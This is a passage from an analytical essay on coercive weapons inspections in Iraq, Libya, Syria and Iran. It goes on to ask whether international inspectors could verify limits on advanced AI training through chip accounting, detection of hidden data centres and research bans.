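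But resolution 1441 also gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and provided for the Council to meet to consider any further breach. If each state could then decide for itself whether to use force, the meeting seems to have had little purpose. Straw replied that most members had opposed saying explicitly that force required a second resolution.

Even Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, was hesitant about the legal case for war. His draft advice of 14 January said that resolution 1441 did not by itself authorise force, according to the Iraq Inquiry. By 27 February he thought a "reasonable case" could be made that 1441 revived the earlier authorisation to use force, if there were strong factual grounds for saying Iraq had failed to take its last chance. He still called a second resolution the safest course. Britain sought one, failed to get it and went to war without it. Its legal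 case then depended on the judgement that Iraq had not cooperated. Most of the Council did not share that judgement, and the inspectors had not finished assessing Iraq's cooperation.

### Was the threat working?

Straw had suggested a "Plan B" at the end of December: postponing military action on the grounds that inspections and the threat of force were together containing Saddam. In early March he was still discussing a permanent, tougher inspection regime, perhaps with a no-fly zone over the whole country.

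Events over the next two months supported him. Iraq was destroying missiles it had wanted to keep, reconnaissance aircraft were flying, and the nuclear questions were nearly settled. Inspectors were preparing to interview scientists abroad. The Iraq Inquiry concludes that diplomatic options remained and that military action was "not a last resort". Most Council members said much the same at the time.

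Supporters of the war could reply that the army was producing this cooperation. Iraq admitted the inspectors only after Bush threatened to act, and became more helpful only as troops gathered. It had soon abandoned the promises it made in 1998. If the troops had gone home, Iraq would probably have begun to bargain again, and sanctions were too weak to stop it. The Iraq Survey Group's finding that Saddam still hoped to rebuild some weapons strengthens this case. France and Russia wanted the inspections to continue, but those inspections depended on an American threat that neither country wanted carried out.

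This is a good argument that the inspections needed continuing pressure, but a weaker one for invading in March. The Carnegie plan proposed a smaller force that could stay for up to two years, although nobody knows whether the countries involved would have paid for it and stayed united. Iraq had already disarmed, apart from the missiles, so less cooperation would mainly have endangered the monitoring that kept it from rearming. Governments would have had time to respond while inspectors were still in the country.

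Washington did not consider continued inspections an acceptable outcome. Bush wanted Saddam either disarmed or gone by early 2003, and in December he had concluded that Saddam would not disarm. The threat of force had got inspectors back into Iraq, and Saddam was still making concessions under it, but the administration no longer believed that concessions could be enough.

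## Has force won inspectors access in other countries?

Three later cases also combined weapons inspections with threats of force. Libya and Syria gave up most of their banned weapons and admitted inspectors, though both kept something back. Inspectors were already in Iran when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. At the end of November 2026, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

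| | Libya, 2003 | Syria, 2013 | Iran, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What others demanded** | An end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and longer-range missiles | All its chemical weapons | Access to the bombed sites and an account of its enriched uranium |
| **What they threatened** | Continued US sanctions; no open threat of attack, but US forces had just invaded Iraq | US air strikes | UN sanctions and further attacks, both of which followed |
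| **What they promised** | An end to US sanctions and normal relations | No strikes if Syria disarmed | In June 2026, an end to the war, to threats of force and eventually to sanctions |
| **What access followed** | Wide access within weeks | Access to declared sites within weeks, during a civil war | Undamaged sites until February 2026, then one power station |

### Libya and the argument over the Iraq war

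Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and offered to discuss their weapons programmes. They then held nine months of secret talks with British and American officials. In October Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its programmes. The United States soon flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment, and international inspectors checked what remained.

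President Bush and his officials said the Iraq war had helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, to give up his weapons programs. The timing partly supports this claim. Libya made its first approach days before the invasion and announced its decision six days after US troops captured Saddam.

But Libya had been trying to end its isolation for years. Martin Indyk, who had negotiated with Libyan officials for the Clinton administration, wrote that they had offered in 1999 to give up their chemical weapons. Washington first wanted a settlement over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, credited an explicit offer to lift sanctions if Libya verifiably disarmed.

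The war may have hastened a deal that Libya already wanted, and the seized cargo made its weapons program harder to deny. Nobody can say with much confidence how much each of these mattered. Libya also had relatively little to give up, since its engineers were far from building a bomb and much of their equipment was still in crates.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and NATO began a bombing campaign under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels overthrew and killed him. The new authorities then declared chemical shells that he had hidden from inspectors, so Libya, the model case of voluntary disarmament, had not fully disarmed under him.

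Gaddafi's fall damaged later assurances more than the hidden shells did. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, said in a speech that Gaddafi had handed his nuclear equipment to the West in return for empty promises. *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026), an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, still uses Libya to warn states that are considering giving up weapons.

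Western governments arguably kept their side of the bargain. Libya got its sanctions relief, and nobody had promised Gaddafi help against his own people. But that will do little to reassure a ruler who fears for his life, because a new quarrel can always arise after he has disarmed.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. President Obama prepared to bomb Syria but then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia, Syria's ally, took up a remark by the US secretary of state that Syria could avoid an attack by surrendering its chemical weapons. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a timetable for the surrender, and the Security Council made it binding.

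Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous part of it at sea. This was a large achievement during a civil war. The threat of strikes helped. It also helped that the deal did not require Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, to leave office, and that he had a powerful ally that wanted it to work.

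But the declaration was false. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps in it, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent that Syria had supposedly given up, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the government. The United States struck an air base in response, and a year later attacked chemical weapons sites with Britain and France. Neither attack produced a declaration that the OPCW could accept as complete.

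The threat of force in 2013 led Syria to give up most of the chemical weapons it declared, but did not make it declare all of them. Inspectors got a better chance to fill the gaps in that declaration only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then had a list of more than a hundred possible sites to examine.

### What inspectors knew about Iran before the strikes

Iran belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to accept IAEA safeguards. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb. That agreement broke down, and by 2025 Iran was enriching to 60%. Weapons normally use about 90%.

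Inspectors had lost access to parts of Iran's nuclear programme long before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran shut them out of its centrifuge workshops and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By May 2025 the agency had admitted losing continuous knowledge of the programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

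Inspectors could still enter the declared plants and count what was there. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The inspectors asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed, but Israel attacked the next day and the agency cancelled the visit. A year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

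### Access after June 2025

The United States joined Israel's campaign on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites, and the campaign ended on 24 June. A think tank estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, as UNSCOM had done in December 1998. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

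The table below draws on two IAEA reports and, for the later months, on news reports. The second IAEA report is *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

| Period | Pressure and promises | Where inspectors went |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | European governments begin restoring UN sanctions | Bushehr nuclear power station |
| September–November 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree on procedures in Cairo; UN sanctions return | Seven of the 13 undamaged facilities |
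| December 2025–February 2026 | Iran has cancelled the Cairo agreement; US-Iranian talks begin in February | The other undamaged facilities, except an unfinished power station |
| March–early June 2026 | War, then a ceasefire in April | Bushehr |
| Mid-June–November 2026 | A US-Iranian memorandum; referral to the Security Council | Bushehr |

Even the first Bushehr visits had a special cause. Russia insisted on them because its nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran required inspectors to verify refuelling there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

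Iran came closest to opening the bombed sites in the Cairo agreement of 9 September 2025. The agreement set out procedures for inspecting every declared facility, and Iran agreed to report on the damaged ones and the material in them. Britain, France and Germany had started a 30-day process to restore UN sanctions less than two weeks earlier, and that threat may have helped persuade Iran to sign. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran had said it would suspend the agreement if they did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

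In practice Iran continued to admit inspectors to some undamaged sites. It formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium. It never delivered the report on the damaged sites.

### The dispute over threats

In a February 2026 letter to the IAEA, Iran explained its refusal by saying that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards unworkable, and that "the elimination of such threats would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran could not make its legal obligations conditional on an end to threats it perceived.

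Grossi had the better legal argument, because Iran's safeguards agreement contains no such condition. But he could not meet Iran's demand, since only the United States and Israel could stop the threats. Iran had also not answered his offer to discuss how inspectors might enter the bombed sites, so it is unclear whether safer conditions would have changed its behaviour.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February, and officials planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA stopped its work there for the second time in nine months.

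Dawn's article argues that states have little reason to accept safeguards if inspected facilities can still be attacked. Iran is an imperfect example, because it had shut inspectors out of important workshops and the IAEA had found it in breach the day before the first strikes. But the sites that Israel and the United States bombed included plants that inspectors had been visiting, and Iranian officials have since used this as a reason to refuse inspections.

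### The memorandum of June 2026

After an April ceasefire, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that offered Iran much stronger assurances than Iraq ever received. Its first article ended the war and committed both sides to "refrain from the threat or use of force against each other", according to the text an American official read to reporters, published in *Iran live updates* by Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey (2026). The United States promised to lift its naval blockade within 30 days and to end all sanctions on a schedule that the final deal would set, which was due within 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend the talks.

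In a memorandum of understanding with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, according to i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*. The preferred way to deal with its enriched uranium was to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States would immediately allow Iran to export oil and would work with its partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.

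The two governments also promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. This mattered because Washington's stated aim had alternated between disarming Iran and changing its government in the weeks before the war, according to The Indian Express's *US-Iran MoU*. Iraq had faced similar uncertainty after 1997.

American officials described the benefits more cautiously. They said that releases of frozen money would depend on "verifiable milestones" and that US forces would stay at their existing level during the talks (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*). The memorandum delayed the forces' departure until after a final deal. Tying rewards to particular steps is close to what Pauly's theory recommends, but Iran had to begin complying while the forces that had attacked it were still nearby.

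On 24 June Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections did not reach the bombed sites. In early September Iran's mission in Vienna urged Grossi to call on the United States and Israel to stop their "unlawful attacks", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The same article reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, described a naval blockade as part of the pressure on Iran.

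The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either could veto any action by the Council. Vaez called the referral "an exercise in futility".

### Where matters stood in November 2026

On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. He suspected that the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

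His suspicion is self-serving but hard to dismiss. The safeguards agreement requires inspectors to report which tunnels survived, and the same report would help an air force plan its next attack. American planners benefited from UNSCOM's information in 1998.

Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. At the end of the month Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, answered that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). But Grossi had told the board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

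By then, the agency was asking for less. In its November report, it encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also repeated that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use.

### The missing uranium

By the IAEA's standard, Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If so, up to 240 kg could be somewhere else, enough for about five weapons. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

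Satellites are a poor substitute for these checks. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but satellite pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Chatham House points out that without inspectors, diplomats have to rely on each country's own intelligence and have no agreed facts to start negotiating from.

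The bombing also made Iran's uranium harder to account for, much as Iraq made its weapons harder to account for by destroying them without witnesses. Iraq never gave UNSCOM a reliable figure for how much anthrax it had made, whereas the IAEA had a good figure for Iran's uranium on the eve of the war. But if Iran now said that 100 kg had escaped from broken containers or lay under a collapsed tunnel, inspectors would have to search contaminated rubble to check, and might be unable to tell a real loss from a hidden stock.

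The strikes achieved something inspections had not by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities. A government that mainly wanted to stop enrichment at those plants could call this a success, but there was less information than before about where the uranium was.

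### Duelfer's case for and against the Iraqi model

During the 2026 war, Duelfer considered whether the arrangements imposed on Iraq in 1991 could work in Iran. He expected the war to end with a political agreement and intrusive inspections, which might cover missiles and other weapons as well as the nuclear programme.

Duelfer saw clear attractions in the Iraqi model, which combined the most intrusive inspections since the Versailles Treaty of 1919 with an oil embargo and the option of renewed force. He acknowledged that the arrangement had structural problems but did not discuss Iraq's doubts that compliance would bring relief.

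His main objection was that nobody was in a good position to run such a system in Iran. He could hardly imagine the Security Council creating another UNSCOM. The IAEA had the expertise, and governments might give it special coercive powers, but it answered to many members with conflicting interests. A purely American inspectorate would lack international standing. He mentioned two other possibilities, the Board of Peace, which Trump had set up, and a new organisation created for the purpose, but did not recommend either.

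The work would also be harder than ordinary arms inspection. War destroys or scatters the records and equipment that inspectors need. Duelfer warned of unexploded bombs, leaking toxic material and armed groups that the government might not control. He thought the inspections would need people on the ground, with a significant risk of casualties, even if the war needed no American ground troops.

He also admitted he did not know what outcome Trump wanted, and urged officials to decide in advance what they would accept. That advice may be the most useful part of his argument, because a government that has not decided when it will stop cannot credibly promise to stop.

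Iran negotiated the June memorandum while it still had influence over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil, whereas Iraq had accepted the Security Council's terms in 1991 after a military defeat. Iran obtained a US promise not to attack again, which would have removed the military threat that Duelfer considered central to the Iraqi model.

### What three cases can support

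In Libya and Syria, inspectors gained access through deals that left the rulers in power. Syria's deal averted strikes that Obama had threatened, while Libya had faced no open threat of attack. Iran was bombed, and 17 months later inspectors had not entered the bombed sites. Iraq also kept inspectors out after the Desert Fox bombing in 1998. But bombing doesn't always have this result, since Iraq had accepted UNSCOM in 1991 after a much heavier bombing campaign and a defeat on the ground.

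Libya and Syria also show that a government can give up a great deal under pressure and still hide something. In both countries, inspectors got a fuller picture only after the government fell and new authorities provided it. That history doesn't help persuade a ruler that disclosure is safe.

The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot provide a success rate for threats. They are well known because each became an international crisis. The comparison leaves out countries that disarmed without such a threat, as South Africa did, and it also leaves out North Korea, which built nuclear weapons and has not been invaded. Libya, Syria and Iran were all far weaker than the United States, and none of them had a nuclear weapon.

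## Could inspectors establish that a state is not building advanced AI?

With good access, inspectors could probably establish that a state was not training very large AI systems in big data centres, but they could not rule out that someone there was using a few hundred hidden chips, or developing better training methods with only a handful. How much that matters depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs, and that amount keeps falling.

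Much of the recent research on this question comes from people who want strict international limits on AI. They have reason to want inspection to work, so the gaps they admit deserve particular attention.

### What AI development leaves behind

Iraq's weapons programmes left import records, contaminated soil and large factories. AI development leaves different traces.

| Trace | Nearest equivalent in Iraq | Main difference |
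|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Imported growth medium | Inspectors can count chips one by one, but chips have many lawful uses |
| Buildings | Tarmiya and Al Hakam | Large data centres need unusual cooling; small ones look ordinary |
| Electricity | Tarmiya's buried cable | The load is heavy and runs day and night |
| Staff | More than 150 germ weapons workers | A small site needs very few people |
| Network traffic inside a site | None | It can show training, but only to someone with access |
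| Algorithms and finished models | The papers in the car park | Anyone can copy them in minutes |

Chips keep no residue of their past use, unlike the soil at Al Hakam, which held anthrax spores. A chip used in a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors therefore have to record the work while it happens or find the files it produced. The main product is the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Even a large model's weights can fit on a few portable drives.

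Inspectors have their best chance of detecting a secret training run in data centres that the state has declared. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make hiding such a run as hard as taking off from an airport without the controller noticing. That seems fair for declared sites, but inspectors may not know where undeclared ones are.

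In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also think inspectors could control the declared sites, using much the same methods as those in the draft agreement. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole building. But that would take away the lawful use of AI that is supposed to make a halt acceptable.

### Finding the hidden buildings

Undeclared sites are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how much a data centre would stand out at three sizes:

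| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees outside | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

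By one estimate, satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but detection gets much harder below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It rests on one computer program that searched satellite images, found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better than that program.

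These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cryptocurrency mine would be good cover because it also draws heavy power all day. US officials have identified 137 such mines, some using up to 500 MW. Intercepted communications might help, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that interception could reveal, because a careful operator can suppress the signals.

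Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site if nobody is hiding it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI chips* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable. Heat sensors would probably miss a working site except in shallow, calm water, and listening for it would work only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to detect, because only 14 to 17 countries can make full-sized submarine hulls and only about 60 ships lay undersea cables.

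Repairs would be the biggest obstacle to running AI chips in a sealed capsule. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Fixing such faults often requires someone to unplug a part or clean a cable by hand, which is impossible in a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites or disguised factories more likely.

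The same fault rate suggests how many people a hidden site on land would need. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 faults a day, or one every half hour. It would need technicians on every shift and a steady supply of spare parts, and any technician might reveal the site. A site with 1,000 chips would have a fault about every two days, which one or two trusted people could handle.

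### How quickly hidden chips could finish

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers have often used for training. Chips also spend time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate of the useful rate is 4 × 10^14. (The draft agreement's own estimates assume a faster 8-bit format, which makes its times two and a half times shorter.) Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, and to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP they need

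10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

The last column below shows how much of a forbidden run each cluster could complete in the 24 hours the draft gives a state to open a suspected site.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Progress towards 10^24 FLOP in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 3.5% |
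| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 35% |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 3.5 complete runs |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks | 7 complete runs |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 35 complete runs |

Delaying inspectors by a day makes almost no difference to training on a small cluster, but the operators of a site with 100,000 chips could complete three forbidden runs in that time.

A day is also plenty of time to copy the weights and erase the records. Removing the chips would be harder. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 10,000 of them fill 1,250 servers, and other members could search the lorries leaving the site. Inspectors might therefore find the hardware but no proof of what it had been used for, and the draft's rules on military force depend on that proof.

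A higher ceiling on training compute would give inspectors more time. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a total that would take 100,000 chips more than nine months to reach. But a higher ceiling would also let developers legally build much more capable systems.

### A material balance for chips

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's germ weapons by comparing what suppliers had sold with what Iraq could account for. Inspectors could do the same for AI chips, and in some ways it should be easier because there are few sellers and most of the buyers are large companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a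 unique number in a registry and randomly auditing who holds it.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running. If inspectors accounted for 99% of those sales, 200,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing. The world's largest AI data centre had that capacity in February 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Together, the missing chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours, about a seventh of the time a state has to let inspectors in.

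An error of 1% would also be a remarkable achievement. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most estimates have a range in which the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest. Estimates of who uses the chips are no better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 somewhere between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors with access to company accounts would do much better, but some gaps would remain:

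- Chips take time to reach a data centre. The difference between Epoch's two totals implies that about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running.
- Old chips break, and Epoch does not subtract them. A state could say it had scrapped 50,000, and unless inspectors had watched, they would face the same problem as with the weapons Iraq destroyed alone.
- Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not where they are, and its figures for China leave out smuggled ones. Smuggling is serious enough that Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, set out a plan to stop it.

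Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. (They write "chips", but the total suggests they mean H100-equivalents.) They think inspectors could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million missing, or 5% of the total. A million chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. The draft's request for an explanation and its 24-hour notice take about a week together, so inspectors would arrive too late. If only 1% were missing, or about 200,000 chips, the same run would take two weeks, and inspectors could arrive in time if the Executive Council decided quickly.

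These figures are a worst case because they assume the missing chips are all in one place. 200,000 H100s would need about 300 MW by the power estimate that Teague and colleagues use, and that much power is very hard to hide. A cheating state would more likely split the chips among twenty sites of 10,000, each of which would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP alone. The sites could share one training run if developers learned to train well over slow connections, so Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft agreement, suggests banning research on such training.

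The gap also grows with sales. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error would be 500,000. Starting to track chips early would therefore help a great deal, because once inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing and its chips would wear out over several years.

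### Research on a handful of chips

Because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, the draft agreement also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify a ban on such work. It cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP.

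Eight chips could do that much computation in less than four days, and the draft lets anyone keep sixteen outside monitored sites. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

Small experiments often aren't enough to show whether an idea is useful, though. Developers report that many ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret team with a hundred promising ideas would need a larger cluster to learn which five were worth using, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding that cluster.

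Researchers may be easier to watch than computers. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable systems. He lists 28 ways to check on or discourage them, including interviews, search warrants, undercover operations and rewards for informants. Inspectors could also test permitted models for improvements that the developers cannot explain, since such improvements would be one of the few visible effects of a secret algorithm.

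He guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but admits this is speculative. The guess is most plausible for companies and universities, which need investors and publish their work. A government running its own secret project would not have to fear prosecution at home.

### Why the limits get harder to police

Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. Both numbers are invented, but the table shows how such a trend would shrink the cluster that inspectors have to find.

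| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

After two years the cluster is nearly small enough that satellites might miss it. In the fifth year the training run falls below 10^24 FLOP and becomes legal, though still monitored. To keep the same system out of reach, the treaty's members would have to lower the ceiling, and each reduction would bring more owners under the rules and give inspectors more buildings to check. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of enforcement.

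Chips are also improving, so the machine inspectors are looking for gets physically smaller even if the limit stays the same. Epoch reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. Seven of these chips would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

A ban on research is meant to slow this trend. If it worked perfectly, the requirement would stop falling and the hidden chips would gradually wear out, so inspection would become easier. If secret research continued, the limits on chips would lose their effect. Inspectors can check those limits fairly well, but in the long run the limits depend on a research ban that inspectors can hardly check.

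### Proving a negative

A state can show inspectors what its declared chips are doing and let them search for undeclared ones, but it cannot prove that it has none. As with the empty searches in Iraq in 2003, finding nothing proves little if the search would probably have missed a hidden site.

The chip balance has a further problem that UNSCOM did not face. Suppliers had delivered the missing 17 tons of growth medium to Iraq, so Iraq had to explain what happened to it. If 200,000 chips are missing from a worldwide count, nobody knows which country has them. Washington and Beijing could each suspect the other of having the same chips, even if a reseller had lost track of them or a company had thrown them away.

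When the IAEA finds something ambiguous at a nuclear plant, it often has inspectors count everything again, a process the agency calls "time consuming and costly" (quoted in Baker et al. 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). A recount would settle many disputes about a declared data centre, because chips are separate objects that do not evaporate or spoil, but it would not reveal an undeclared one.

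Governments would therefore have to decide how much doubt they could accept. They might reasonably conclude that no rival was hiding a site with 100,000 chips if satellite images, sales records and informants all supported this. They could not be that confident about a site with 1,000 chips, so the treaty would be safe only if 1,000 chips were too few to do serious harm.

### What inspectors would learn along the way

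More access would reduce the doubt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the best technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish between methods that a government can use from outside and methods that require the other state to let someone in. The second kind exposes secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

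Daley's article in the online magazine War on the Rocks draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the access needed to verify that a state is complying can also show a rival how to hurt it. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo has one purpose and is easy to see from above, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

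A data centre falls between these two cases. It is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, laboratories and the armed forces. To check a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The inspector would also learn how quickly the state could gather computing power in an emergency and which sites its military relies on. A list of data centres would be useful to an air force, much as UNSCOM's records of Iraqi factories were in 1998.

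Daley accepts that better technology can let inspectors learn more while intruding less, as many people hope, but points out that software good enough to detect a forbidden training run can also be used to learn other things from the same data. A series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival might learn from old data with future software. Limiting what inspectors collect leaves more doubt, which opponents of the treaty at home can use to demand more inspections.

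Daley describes a milder agreement, in which the United States and China keep competing but declare their largest training runs. Some secrets would matter less under a full halt. If nobody could train a new model, a rival's training plans would be of little use except to a government that meant to cheat. But military secrets would be just as sensitive, and a halt would need more thorough inspection than a warning system.

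The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, when negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit. The Soviets offered three visits a year, the Americans wanted seven, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests. Governments could make a similar compromise on AI by covering large data centres and leaving out research and small clusters, but those omissions would become more dangerous each year as the compute needed for advanced AI fell.

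### Ways to disclose less

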